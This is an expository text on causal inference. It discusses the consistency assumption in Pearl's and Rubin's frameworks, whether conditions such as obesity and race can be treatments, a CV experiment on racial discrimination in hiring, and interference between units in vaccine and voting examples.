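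To prove this in general, suppose a unit has background u and the first equation gives it the value w. Its observed outcome is Y = u − 2w. Replacing the first equation with W = w changes neither the background nor the second equation, so Y(w) = u − 2w, which is the observed outcome. The same proof works for any pair of equations with exactly one solution, and it doesn't require ignorability. Ann has more pain than Ben after taking the painkiller, although it helps them both, and consistency still holds for each of them.

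Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, derive consistency from a broader principle called composition. Under composition, if an intervention would lead a variable to take a certain value, also forcing the variable to that value changes nothing else. Consistency is the special case with no prior intervention.

The proof relies on the second equation staying the same when someone replaces the first. Schulam and Saria (2017) make this point about Pearl's theorem in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, where they say it reflects an assumption that the relation between each variable and its direct causes is stable and local. Suppose that people who choose the painkiller also lie down, which takes another point off their pain, and that people who take it on orders do not lie down. Ann's observed pain is now 4. A modeller who omits lying down will write Y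 = U − 3W and calculate Ann's Y(1) as 4, which matches her observed pain, as the theorem guarantees. But if Ann takes the tablet on a doctor's orders, her pain will be 5, so the model is wrong about Ann even though the theorem holds within it.

In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, published the same year as Pearl's reply, Robins and Richardson (2010) compared several causal models, including Pearl's structural model. They write that Pearl's model also makes "the consistency assumption", meaning that a treatment's effect on a person does not depend on whether the person chose it or on what other people received. One can accept the theorem and still describe the model this way, because choosing a structural model with these variables already assumes that the effect does not depend on those things.

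### Red paint and toxic vapour

VanderWeele and Cole and Frangakis worried about side effects, and Pearl's example of one is red paint that gives off a toxic vapour. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether red walls cause headaches. Let W = 1 if someone paints the room red, and T = 1 if the red paint intended for that room is the toxic kind. Let V = 1 if there is vapour in the room, and Y = 1 if the occupant gets a headache. Assume that the colour itself is harmless. Then

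V = W × T and Y = V.

Consistency holds here even though a red room causes a headache with one paint and not with the other. The occupant of a room with toxic red paint has Y = 1 and Y(1) = 1, and the occupant of a room with safe red paint has Y = 0 and Y(1) = 0, so the rule needs no exception for paints that have side effects. For Pearl, the vapour belongs in the model, with an arrow from painting to vapour and another from vapour to headache. The investigator can then ask separately about the effect of painting a room red, vapour included, and the effect of the colour alone. Setting V to 0 in every room gives the colour's effect, which is zero in this example.

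Pearl's model needs a value of T even for rooms that nobody painted, and it stores this information in a background variable. If the investigator cannot specify which paint the owner of a white room would have used, the equations do not determine Y(1) for that room. VanderWeele and Hernán's analysis represents the same information with K(1), the version of treatment an untreated person would have received had they been treated.

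### An axiom for potential outcomes that come first

Pearl accepted that the rule has a different status in Rubin's framework. Rubin takes Y(1) and Y(0) as the starting point instead of calculating them from equations, so there is nothing from which to prove the rule. Without the rule, patient 1 could have a Y(1) of seven years, have the operation, and live for two years without contradiction. The rule is therefore an axiom that gives the potential outcomes their empirical meaning. *Causal models on probability spaces* (2019) lists "observational consistency" among its axioms.

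Pearl also conceded that the rule becomes an assumption when someone applies a result to new conditions. In the first of the two aspirin towns, researchers can treat participants' outcomes as values of Y(1) with little risk. A doctor in the second town who uses the first town's figure wrongly assumes that "aspirin" refers to the same thing in both places.

As an axiom, the rule leaves a great deal open, because it ties Y(w) to the data only for people who received w. *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) proves that potential outcomes can obey consistency, ignorability and positivity and still differ from the outcomes that a structural model gives for the same data. Suppose one coin toss decides W and another decides whether Y is 1 or −1. In the structural model, the treatment has no effect on anyone. But potential outcomes can be defined so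 that each person's outcome is Y under the treatment received and −Y under the other. These also obey the consistency rule and are independent of W. The average effect is still zero, but every person now has an individual effect of 2 or −2.

### What goes wrong when versions merge

Although the rule is a theorem for Pearl and an axiom for Rubin, Pearl has maintained that a theorem in one framework is a theorem in the other. Ibeling and Icard show that this needs a condition, because a structural model can reproduce a set of potential outcomes only if one can extend the set to cover every possible intervention without violating composition or a related principle called reversibility. Rubin's framework by itself does not require either principle.

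They also ask where violations come from, using an example that can be adapted to Ann's tablets. Suppose she took an expired aspirin and still has a headache, but a full-strength one would have cleared it. If the two tablets have separate labels, there is no violation. A model that merges them under one label, "aspirin", but keeps only the counterfactual outcome for the full-strength tablet gives Ann W = 1, Y = 1 and Y(1) = 0, so consistency fails. If the model also kept the outcome for the expired tablet, Y(1) would have to be both 0 and 1, so no such model exists.

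Ibeling and Icard prove that any set of potential outcomes, including one that violates composition, can be obtained by merging values in a more detailed model that obeys composition. They interpret SUTVA's ban on hidden versions of treatment as a condition for merging values safely. The result supports Pearl's view that a failure of consistency is a sign of missing detail. However, it doesn't help researchers find that detail, because it doesn't show that the variables in the more detailed model correspond to anything they could measure.

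Ibeling and Icard's other example concerns a step that researchers had treated as mere notation. In a trial where some people do not comply, Joshua Angrist and colleagues showed how to estimate the effect of a treatment among those who do. They named two assumptions, that nobody does the opposite of what the trial assigns and that assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment taken. They also used the same quantity for a person's outcome under the drug whether or not the assignment was specified. Ibeling and Icard construct a family of cases in which both named assumptions hold and the trial's estimate is always 0.5, while the true effect lies anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. In these cases, some people would do well if they took the drug, but would not if they took it and were assigned to the drug, or if they took it and were assigned to the control.

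That sounds absurd because anyone in the trial must have one assignment or the other, and the principle behind this intuition is composition. In a structural model the step follows from the assumption about assignment, but in Rubin's framework ruling such cases out takes a further assumption. Cole and Frangakis asked whether consistency is a definition or an assumption, and the same question therefore arises for a line of notation that many economists use without comment.

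### Equal on the whole, or equal for each person

Some later authors avoid the dispute by weakening consistency. *Causal predictive inference and target trial emulation* (2022) points out that potential outcome models normally link Y to Y(w) for each individual, and that only part of this claim is falsifiable. No experiment can compare a person's observed outcome with her own Y(w), because Y(w) cannot be measured separately. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, keep the testable part, which they call distributional consistency. It requires that, among people who would take w anyway, outcomes have the same distribution whether someone sets their treatment to w or nobody intervenes.

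An investigator could test this by asking people what they are about to choose and then assigning the treatment at random. If people who were going to take the painkiller have more pain when told to take it than similar people left to choose for themselves, the condition fails. This would happen if only people who choose the painkiller for themselves lie down. The ATE is still identified under the weaker condition, as it is under the version for averages. Richardson and Robins still regard equality for each individual as natural in a theory of potential outcomes, but their results do not need it.

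*Distribution-consistency Structural Causal Models* (2024) objects to the individual rule more directly. It gives the example of a student of average ability who gets an exceptionally high score through luck. The paper argues that the consistency rule predicts the same high score on a retest under the same conditions, whereas a sensible person would predict an average one. It therefore requires only that Y(w) and the observed Y have the same distribution for a given individual.

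The example is a weaker objection to the rule than it seems, because the student at the retest is a new unit, as Ann was on Thursday, and the rule implies nothing about the new score. The disagreement is about what Y(w) should describe. If Y(w) is the outcome on that one occasion, luck included, the high score is the right answer. If Y(w) is what the student tends to score, one observed result is only a draw from a distribution, and the individual rule is the wrong one to use.

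### What remains of the disagreement

VanderWeele's later writing is closer to Pearl than the 2009 exchange suggests. In the appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, VanderWeele (2018) calls a hypothetical intervention well defined for an outcome Y when the event W = w, the state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail one value of Y for each individual, or one distribution. He believes this roughly matches Pearl's practice of setting W to w without stating how, but adds that Pearl's operation makes sense only if W = w is specific enough to fix the outcome. He still describes the consistency assumption as violated when different versions of W = w would lead to different outcomes, because Y(w) is then not well defined.

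Pearl would describe the same case as an incomplete model. Both he and VanderWeele have to know how a person might receive the treatment and whether the differences matter for the outcome. VanderWeele records this as an assumption about the index k, and Pearl records it in the variables and arrows of a graph. With either approach, researchers would miss a toxic vapour that nobody had thought of.

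Philosophers disagree about how much such differences matter. Markus (2021), in *Causal effects and counterfactual conditionals*, accepts that Pearl's theory can be rewritten in Rubin's notation, but holds that the theories differ too much for any stronger equivalence. Weinberger (2022), in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*, replies that the differences reflect practical modelling choices. Weinberger seems closer to right about consistency, since Pearl and VanderWeele would predict the same outcomes given the same versions of the treatment and the same account of their effects.

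The choice still has practical consequences. A graph can show why versions differ, and so whether the investigator should hold the vapour fixed or let it vary with the paint, whereas the index k only marks that they differ. But a missing arrow looks the same whether the modeller ruled out the vapour or never considered it, while a written assumption that all red paints are equivalent gives readers a specific claim to dispute. Many epidemiologists still list consistency among their assumptions. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* does so, and cites Cole and Frangakis, VanderWeele and Pearl together in explaining it.

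## Which conditions can count as treatments: obesity, race and other disputed causes

An instruction to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day is vague, but someone could easily make it precise. Some conditions that researchers describe as causes are harder to turn into an instruction. People talk about the effect of obesity on lifespan or of sex on pay, but no trial has ever assigned anyone a body mass index or a sex. Rubin limited such claims in a 1975 paper with the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which Holland made famous in 1986.

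The slogan exists because a treated unit's Y(0) describes something that did not happen, so its value depends on which alternative we imagine. If W = 1 means taking a tablet, the alternative is leaving it in the packet and otherwise having the same day. But if W = 1 means being a woman, W = 0 could stand for many different lives, with different outcomes. Until someone states how the alternative would have come about, Y(0) has no single value, and neither does Y(1) − Y(0).

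Imbens and Rubin begin with three everyday claims: that a headache went away because of an aspirin, that a woman got a good job because she went to college, and that a girl has long hair because she is a girl. The claims differ only in how precise they are. The alternative to taking the aspirin is clear, though the claim doesn't specify a dose. The alternative to college could be the army or an artists' colony, among others, but a speaker can make the claim more precise by choosing one. This is much harder with the hair claim. The alternative might be a Y chromosome at conception, or the same girl with parents who raised her as a boy, but someone who named a definite action could make the claim tolerably precise.

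Holland took a stricter view, that a cause must be something to which the unit could have been exposed differently, at least in principle. He considered three explanations for a woman doing well in an exam. Coaching can be a cause because her teacher could have withheld it. Studying is a less clear case because it was her own choice, and it is harder to say what would have made her choose otherwise. Holland denied that being a woman could be a cause at all. He called sex and race *attributes*, and argued that a person with a different attribute would no longer be the same unit. On this view, a gap between men's and women's exam scores is an association, however carefully one measures it.

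### Three trials and one observational study

Obesity seems a more plausible treatment than sex because people gain and lose weight. Many observational studies had reported that obesity strongly raises mortality, usually defining it as a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, where BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Hernán and Taubman (2008) argued in *Does obesity shorten life?* that such studies violate consistency, because they do not state which interventions on BMI they compare, and two methods of reaching the same BMI might leave the same person with different chances of survival.

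Jones (2024) summarises their thought experiment in *Paper 1*, a set of reading notes. It begins with three randomised trials meant to guide a policy on obesity. One tests an exercise programme, another a diet and the third both, each against carrying on as usual. All three programmes reduce BMI and mortality, but they reduce mortality by different amounts. A government could choose the programme that saves the most lives, but none of the trials gives the effect of obesity, because each estimates the effect of its own programme.

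Someone then runs an observational study that compares the death rates of people with different BMIs, adjusts for other risk factors and reports a single figure for the effect of obesity. Three randomised trials could not answer this causal question, and Hernán and Taubman explain that the observational figure depends on an assumption the analyst has not stated. One possible assumption is that every way of changing BMI has the same effect on mortality, which is unlikely. The other is that the figure describes a composite intervention, which nobody could carry out, that would shift the causes of body weight among obese people until they matched those of everyone else. This intervention resembles the random draw of versions that VanderWeele and Hernán later analysed.

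Hernán and Robins make the same point in *Causal Inference* about one man, Zeus. In one universe he gains 20 kg between the ages of 35 and 40 because he exercises less, and he dies of a heart attack at 49. In another he gains the same 20 kg because he eats more, and he has no fatal heart attack before 50. His outcome under "a weight gain of 20 kg" is therefore both death and survival. A weight-loss pill would avoid this problem because taking it is an action in itself and requires no further decision about diet or exercise.

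Leaving the intervention unstated also makes the other assumptions harder to judge. Ignorability may require adjusting for different covariates when the intervention is a diet than when it is surgery, so an investigator who has named neither cannot say what to adjust for. Positivity is also harder to assess, because it is unclear which people could not have received the treatment.

### How precisely to state an intervention

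Hernán returned to the subject in his 2016 essay *Does water kill?*. That question has no answer as it stands, because the effect depends on whether people drink the water or fall into it, how much there is, and whether it carries cholera. On his Harvard page, Hernán lists the effect of obesity on mortality among the questions that people take for granted but that are not good scientific questions.

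For a study of exercise, Hernán and Robins would specify the duration, frequency, intensity and type, and what people would otherwise do with the time. They would not specify whether someone runs round the park clockwise or anticlockwise, because scientists agree that the direction makes no difference to health. An intervention is *sufficiently well defined* when any remaining vagueness would not affect the outcome. Hernán and Robins admit that nobody can be certain that an intervention meets this standard. Experts judge it from what they know at the time, and would have to revise their judgement if, for example, someone found that leaning to the right while running was harmful.

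A study can partly meet this standard. A simple comparison of obese and non-obese people at age 40 implicitly corresponds to a trial in which obese people become lean overnight, perhaps through a massive liposuction. Hernán and Robins suggest a slower intervention, in which people lose 5% of their BMI each year from age 40 for as long as it remains above 25. Someone who starts at 35 would need seven years to get below 25. Y(w) remains somewhat vague because the intervention still doesn't specify how people lose the weight, but real people might at least be able to lose it at this pace.

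If even that is impossible, Hernán and Robins recommend using the data only for prediction. Obese people die earlier on average, so a doctor can use obesity to identify patients at high risk. But this association does not show whether obesity causes early death, as smoking causes lung cancer, or only predicts it, as carrying a lighter predicts lung cancer.

### Pearl's reply: the effect of obesity itself

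Pearl (2018) replied to Hernán and Taubman in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?*, whose title extends theirs and refers to New York City's 2012 rule against large sugary drinks. He argues that obesity can have an effect of its own, which does not depend on how anyone changes it. In his theory, setting W to w means that nature changes W and leaves everything else alone, especially the processes that respond to W.

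An invented example shows the advantage of Pearl's approach. Suppose an inactive obese man has a 20% risk of dying within ten years, with 4 percentage points due to excess fat and 6 to inactivity. Weight-loss surgery would itself add 3 points.

| Way of ending his obesity | What else changes | Risk of death | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | He is no longer inactive | 10% | 10 |
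| Diet | Nothing | 16% | 4 |
| Surgery | He faces the risk of the operation | 19% | 1 |
| Pearl's ideal intervention | Nothing, by definition | 16% | 4 |

Hernán and Taubman would ask which of the first three rows is the effect of obesity. Pearl would answer that it is 4 points. Every method removes the same 4 points and adds side effects of its own, so someone who knows both can work out each method's total effect.

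The 4 is difficult to find. Trials of the three methods would report reductions of 10, 4 and 1, but researchers couldn't tell from those numbers that diet is the method without side effects. The trials would report the same reductions if losing fat accounted for only 2 of the diet's 4 points and eating less salt accounted for the other 2. Pearl accepts that identifying the effect takes further conditions, but he replies that researchers can find those conditions only if they first accept that the effect exists.

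Pearl supports the definition with uncontroversial examples. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of air in it, but drivers still talk about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a road feels. Doctors discuss the effects of blood pressure, although every way of lowering it has other effects too. Pearl also points out that a government can ban cigarette advertising but cannot make people stop smoking. Researchers still want to know what smoking does to the lungs, because that effect is biologically stable, whereas people's response to advertising varies from place to place.

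Pearl's last example is less convincing. A salesman offers you a drug that has been shown to reduce obesity, and you know that obesity has no effect on anything you care about. Pearl says you would send him away. But the drug might help you in some other way, just as exercise would still be good for the man in the table if his fat were harmless. This knowledge rules out only a benefit that comes through weight, so it justifies refusing the drug only if weight loss is the reason offered for buying it.

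Pearl also grants that BMI, the measure used in the disputed studies, is only a coarse proxy, and that obesity should be a list of several factors. A muscular man and a flabby one can both have a BMI of 27, so setting BMI to 27 is what Pearl calls a partly specified action, like painting a wall "red or blue". He accepts that such an action yields a range of values unless one adds further assumptions. Total cholesterol had the same defect, but tyre pressure does not, because the tyre wall responds to that one number. Hernán and Taubman therefore seem right about BMI, and Pearl seems right that body fat, if described fully enough, would have a definite effect, whether or not anyone could estimate it.

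### Critics who found the restriction too narrow

Other epidemiologists worried more about what would happen to their field if the slogan became a rule than about obesity itself. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) described a "restricted potential outcomes approach" that, as they saw it, allowed causal claims only about interventions people can carry out. Under this approach, they wrote, nobody could say that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year, only that exercise could prevent 100,000 deaths among obese people, diet 50,000 and liposuction none.

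Their simplest objection is that many causes are beyond human control. Heat waves kill people, and mutations make bacteria resistant to drugs. What people can control also changes over time. Doctors regarded high cholesterol as a cause of heart disease long before statins let them lower it effectively, and they had to study it as a cause to find the treatment. Variants of the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, which raise the risk of breast cancer, may now be in the position cholesterol was in before statins.

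They also accuse Hernán and Taubman of a double standard. Hernán and Taubman treated an hour of strenuous exercise a day as a well-defined treatment, unlike obesity, but the hour could be spent running, cycling, boxing or playing rugby, which may have very different effects on mortality. If the investigator specifies running, someone can ask whether sprinting differs from middle-distance running, and then whether running 100 metres differs from running 200. A researcher who had to settle all such questions first would never start the study.

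Hernán and Robins's appeal to expert agreement stops this regress in practice, though by judgement rather than definition. It also explains why obesity and running are different cases. Experts have good reasons to think that surgery and exercise affect survival differently, and much weaker reasons to think that 100 metres and 200 metres do. The critics are right that the standard is a matter of degree, but it can still distinguish these two cases.

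The critics and Hernán and Robins agree about another of the critics' examples, drugs that lower blood pressure. These drugs work through several mechanisms, but by and large patients benefit whichever one they take, so the critics see no point in specifying the drug. Hernán and Robins use almost the same example and allow that investigators may be willing to assume that the choice of drug is irrelevant. This assumption is called treatment-variation irrelevance, and the critics make it without using the name.

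The critics' best example is the debate over smoking and lung cancer. In the 1950s R. A. Fisher suggested that some people's genetic makeup made them likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Only a trial lasting decades could have tested this directly. Lung cancer, however, had become far more common within a few decades, too fast for a change in the population's genes to explain, and this persuaded people that smoking was a cause. A rise over time is weak evidence for a cause by itself, but this one ruled out the main rival explanation without anyone having to specify an intervention on smoking.

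*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* (Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt, 2017) distinguishes the claim that an exposure causes a disease from the claim that it raises the risk by 20%. The second claim requires a clear definition of the exposure and of what it is being compared with, while the first can hold even when these are quite vague. In the obesity example, all three methods lower the man's risk, so "ending his obesity would help him" is true for each of them, but the size of the reduction differs among them. If surgery had added 5 points of risk instead of 3, even whether ending his obesity would help him would have depended on the method.

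### Well defined, though not humanly feasible

VanderWeele, Hernán, Robins and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen replied in a letter that the critics had attacked a straw man, since an intervention has to be well defined but people need not be able to carry it out. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in their *Authors' Reply*, welcomed this as the clearest statement they had seen of the point, but asked what an intervention is if it is not something people do. They argued that if it only means adjusting a variable such as exercise and leaving the rest alone, one could adjust obesity in the same way, and neither adjustment guarantees a single outcome.

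The critics also distinguished three positions that VanderWeele and his co-authors might take. The strictest is that obesity and race cannot be causes unless someone specifies an intervention on them. A milder one is that they may be causes, but the theory deals with easier ones for now. The third, which the critics held, is that they are causes and that studying them takes broader approaches than the current theory. The critics considered the milder position close to their own and thought the letter expressed it. However, Hernán and Taubman had written that without well-defined interventions causal effects "cannot be defined, much less computed", which sounds like the strictest position.

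Daniel and colleagues agree with the letter and point to existing work on exposures nobody can control. One study estimated how many intensive care patients would have died if none had caught an infection in hospital, although no known measure would prevent every infection. The estimate is informative about the harm infections do, but it does not predict the benefit of a prevention programme, which would probably have other effects too.

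In 2018, VanderWeele addressed the critics' question using the definition that requires W = w, the state of the universe and the laws of nature to together determine each person's outcome. Under this definition, a hypothetical intervention need only be a condition that might have held, specified precisely enough to meet this requirement. VanderWeele's examples show that whether a condition qualifies is a separate question from whether people could bring it about.

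| Hypothetical change | Could people make it? | Is it well defined? |
|---|---|---|
| A patient takes pill A in the morning instead of pill B | Yes | Yes, if no other detail matters to the outcome |
| A patient takes pill A at an unstated time | Yes | No, if the time of day matters to the outcome |
| A person has a different variant of one gene | Not at present | Yes |
| A town's temperature is 30 degrees instead of 40 | No | No, because the wind, the air pressure and the neighbouring towns could differ in many ways |

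VanderWeele thinks human actions seem clearer than other changes because we can easily imagine a person choosing differently while the rest of the world stays the same. It is much harder to imagine a cooler town with nothing else changed. A human action is often a good way to make a counterfactual precise, but the examples of the gene and the pill taken at an unstated time show that it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

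Pearl objects to the verdict on temperature. He argues that, as with any other variable, one should hold the wind and air pressure at their present values, change the temperature alone and see what follows. This gives a definite answer by choosing one of the many possible states of the world, and VanderWeele allows anyone to remove an ambiguity this way. But the choice may not be useful, since a city planner may learn very little from the effect of a cool town surrounded by hot ones.

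In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, the philosopher Zili Dong explains well-defined interventions in terms of well-defined effects, rather than the other way around. Dong proposes that an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. Exercise could then be a good intervention for learning about the effects of exercise but a bad one for learning about the effects of body fat.

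The slogan can be read in two ways. Hernán and Robins take it to mean that causal inference needs sufficiently well-defined interventions, and note that researchers could study the effects of genetic variants before anyone could modify a gene. VanderWeele counts Holland among a minority who require a manipulation that people could realistically make, although Holland's phrase "in principle" suggests a weaker requirement. In *Inconsistent consistency*, Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues (2025) evaluated the well-defined intervention assumption in applied epidemiological research.

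### Race as an attribute and race on a CV

Holland's exclusion of race never satisfied people who study discrimination. Pearl requires only that other things respond to a cause, so he counts race as a cause of discrimination just as he counts the moon as a cause of tides. Daniel and colleagues think that whether race is a cause matters little to epidemiology, because "race causes disease" is a claim of the vaguer kind. They ask for more precision when a claim includes a number. If a researcher reports that a group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of some disease "had they been Afro-Caribbean", readers need to know whether these people are to be Afro-Caribbean from conception and whether their genes are to be different, because Y(1) differs with each answer.

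Some questions about race avoid this problem because the treatment is someone else's perception of a person's race. Hernán and Robins give a parallel example about obesity. If an employer decides whom to interview from a CV and a photograph, the treatment is obesity as the employer sees it. Whether the applicant became obese through diet or inactivity does not matter, because the employer cannot tell.

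The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used a name in the same way in their 2004 paper "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" They sent almost 5,000 fictitious CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each CV a name common among either white or black Americans. Most employers received four CVs, two stronger and two weaker, with one name of each kind in each pair. The outcome was whether the employer called or wrote to request an interview.

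CVs with white names received a response 9.65% of the time and CVs with black names 6.45% of the time, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. At these rates, an applicant with a white name would have to send about 10 applications for each response and an applicant with a black name about 15. A better CV raised the response rate by about 2 percentage points for white names and about half a point for black names.

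Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment satisfies even a strict reading of Holland because the unit is an application that a particular employer reads, and W is the name at the top. They could have printed either name on any CV, so Y(1) and Y(0) are both well defined, and neither requires imagining a person of a different race. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable.

The result is therefore the effect of a name on an employer's response to a fixed CV. It is strong evidence of discrimination at that step, but it leaves out much of what people mean by the effect of race, including the schooling and earlier jobs that determine what a real applicant can put on a CV, what happens at the interview, and jobs that people find through friends. Because the experiment holds constant many of the things through which race has its effect, 3.2 points is not the total effect of race on getting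 work.

The study also used several names for each race, so the treatment had several versions. Response rates for the black women's names ranged from about 2% for Aisha to almost 10% for Ebony. Some of this spread must be chance, since each name appeared on only a couple of hundred CVs. But a name can also suggest social class, and employers may respond to that as well as to race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that class explained the racial gap in responses. Still, they randomised names, and interpreting the results as an effect of perceived race requires an assumption about what employers infer from a name.

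For questions that cannot be studied with CVs, VanderWeele and the epidemiologist Whitney Robinson proposed changing something other than race. Broadbent and colleagues quote their 2014 view that there are "no reasonable hypothetical interventions when race itself is the exposure", and describe their alternative as estimating what remains after subtracting the effects of more manipulable factors. Suppose that 12 in every 1,000 people in one group die each year and 8 in another, and that giving the first group the second group's distribution of childhood income would lower its rate to 10. Equalising childhood income would then halve the gap, from 4 deaths per 1,000 to 2. The calculation needs a clear intervention on income, but uses race only to define the groups being compared.

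*Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* (2025) makes a similar point about socioeconomic status, which has too many components to satisfy consistency. Inequality researchers often want to know which policies along the pathway from exposure to outcome would narrow the gap, without changing the exposure itself. The remaining gap is harder to interpret. In the example, the other 2 deaths per 1,000 might reflect discrimination by doctors, air pollution, or wealth that childhood income does not capture, and the figure would change if the researcher also equalised one of those.

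## When one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome

Raising some families' incomes may also change the lives of neighbours whose incomes stay the same, because the families spend money in local shops. The neighbours' outcomes then depend on other families' treatment, so Y(1) and Y(0) no longer have single values for each neighbour. Aronow and colleagues use an example of two people who share a house to show how far this can mislead an experimenter. Suppose a campaign can phone either of them before an election. Each person votes if the campaign phones the other, and otherwise stays at home.

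| Whom the campaign phones | (W₁, W₂) | Does person 1 vote? | Does person 2 vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 only | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Person 1 only | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The call a person receives never affects whether that person votes. An experimenter who doesn't know this rule will compare people who got a call with people who didn't, and the result will depend on how she chose whom to call.

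| How the experimenter decides | Average vote with a call | Average vote without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin picks one of the two people | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A coin picks both people or neither | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Each person has a separate coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first design, the person who gets the call always has a housemate who didn't, and so never votes. In the second, anyone who gets a call has a housemate who got one too. The third makes all four lists equally likely, so half the people who get a call have a housemate who also got one. All three experiments are properly randomised, but their results differ because person 1's Y(1) is 0 if person 2 gets no call and 1 if person 2 gets one, and each design produces these two values in different proportions.

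There is a single effect if we define each person's treatment as their housemate's treatment, D, so that D₁ = W₂ and D₂ = W₁. Each person then votes when D = 1 and stays at home when D = 0, so the effect is +1 under all three designs. The ordinary comparison gave +1 in the second design because housemates there always receive the same treatment, which makes W and D equal. However, choosing D required knowledge of how the household works, which the experimenter didn't have.

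### Why one experiment cannot reveal the rule

Suppose the experimenter uses only the first design, in many households. Everyone who gets a call stays at home and everyone else votes. These records fit the obvious conclusion, that calls put people off voting, exactly as well as they fit the true rule. But the two rules make opposite predictions about lists that the coin never produces.

| Whom the campaign phones | If each votes when the other gets a call | If each votes unless they get a call |
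|---|---|---|
| One person | The other person votes | The other person votes |
| Nobody | Neither votes | Both vote |
| Both | Both vote | Neither votes |

A campaign manager who is deciding whether to phone everyone needs to know which rule is true, and this experiment can't settle it.

Aronow and colleagues use this gap to separate SUTVA from a weaker condition, the *no unmodeled revealable variation assumption* (NURVA). Both require that two lists of treatments that give a unit the same exposure also give it the same outcome. NURVA requires this only for lists that the experiment had some chance of producing, while SUTVA requires it for every feasible list. If a person's exposure is whether they get a call themselves, NURVA holds in the first design under either rule, because that design has only one list in which person 1 gets a call. SUTVA holds only under the second rule.

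The experimenter would calculate the same estimate under either assumption. When she phones only one person per household, she can say under NURVA that getting the call, rather than having a housemate get it, lowers a person's chance of voting. Under SUTVA she could predict what happens if the campaign phones everybody, but she needs outside knowledge or a different design to justify that assumption. Flipping a separate coin for each person would help, because she could then see that housemates' calls explained why some people who got a call voted and others did not.

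### Interference inside groups only

Many researchers assume that units affect others in their own household, school or town but nobody outside it. The sociologist Michael Sobel called this *partial interference* in a 2006 paper on Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered families in poor neighbourhoods of five cities help with moving. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* summarises his argument. Participants at each site probably knew one another, so a family that left could make life worse for a friend who stayed. The usual comparison of families who received the offer with families who did not then gives the effect of the offer on the first group minus the effect of other people's departures on the second. If those effects are −1 and −3 on some scale of well-being, the comparison gives +2, and the programme looks helpful although it harmed both groups.

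In 2008 Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran proposed an experiment that can measure these effects separately. Their design first randomly assigns each group to a policy, such as vaccinating 30% or 50% of its members, and then randomly chooses which members receive the vaccine. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), a review of the field, dates the start of serious research on interference to their work and a few papers from the same years.

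Ȳ(w; α) denotes the average outcome of people whose own treatment is w when their group follows policy α, and Ȳ(α) denotes the average outcome of everyone in such a group. Hudgens and Halloran defined four effects for two policies α and β.

| Effect | Formula | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Ȳ(1; α) − Ȳ(0; α) | The person's own treatment |
| Indirect | Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(0; β) | The group's policy, for an untreated person |
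| Total | Ȳ(1; α) − Ȳ(0; β) | Both |
| Overall | Ȳ(α) − Ȳ(β) | The policy, for the average member |

The total effect equals the direct effect under α plus the indirect effect, because Ȳ(0; α) cancels in the sum. Without interference, the indirect effect is zero and the direct effect is the ordinary ATE.

Hudgens and Halloran illustrated the effects with a hypothetical cholera vaccine trial based on real data. Two groups vaccinated 50% of their members and three vaccinated 30%, and everyone else received a placebo. Averaging over the groups in each arm gives these yearly numbers of cases per 1,000 people.

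| Coverage | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.240 | 5.876 | 4.785 |
| 50% | 1.767 | 3.063 | 2.415 |

The direct effect is 3.64 cases prevented per 1,000 people at 30% coverage and 1.30 at 50%. The vaccine seems to do much less at the higher coverage because unvaccinated people there are also less likely to catch cholera. Raising coverage from 30% to 50% has an indirect effect of 2.81, a total effect of 4.11 and an overall effect of 2.37, in the same units.

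A health authority would usually want the overall effect, which can be split by who benefits. If coverage among 1,000 people rises from 30% to 50%, the 500 who stay unvaccinated have 1.41 fewer cases in total, the 200 newly vaccinated have 0.82 fewer, and the 300 who would have been vaccinated anyway have 0.14 fewer. More than half of the benefit therefore goes to unvaccinated people. A trial in a single town with 50% coverage would measure only the direct effect of 1.30.

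These estimates are very uncertain even though the trial had more than 130,000 participants, because the indirect effect is a comparison between groups and there were only five. Its standard error is about 1.75, so the data are compatible with no indirect effect. The two groups with 50% coverage also had very different rates, 1.4 and 4.7 cases per 1,000 unvaccinated people. If the rate had been 4.7 in both, the estimated indirect effect would have been 1.2 instead of 2.81.

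Studies of real vaccination programmes have reported large indirect effects, usually without randomisation. Britain began vaccinating infants, children and adolescents against meningococcal C disease in November 1999 and reached about 75% of them. Among those who remained unvaccinated, confirmed cases fell 67%, from 4.08 per 100,000 in 1998–99 to 1.36 in 2001–02. Herd protection is the natural explanation, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the disease was already declining.

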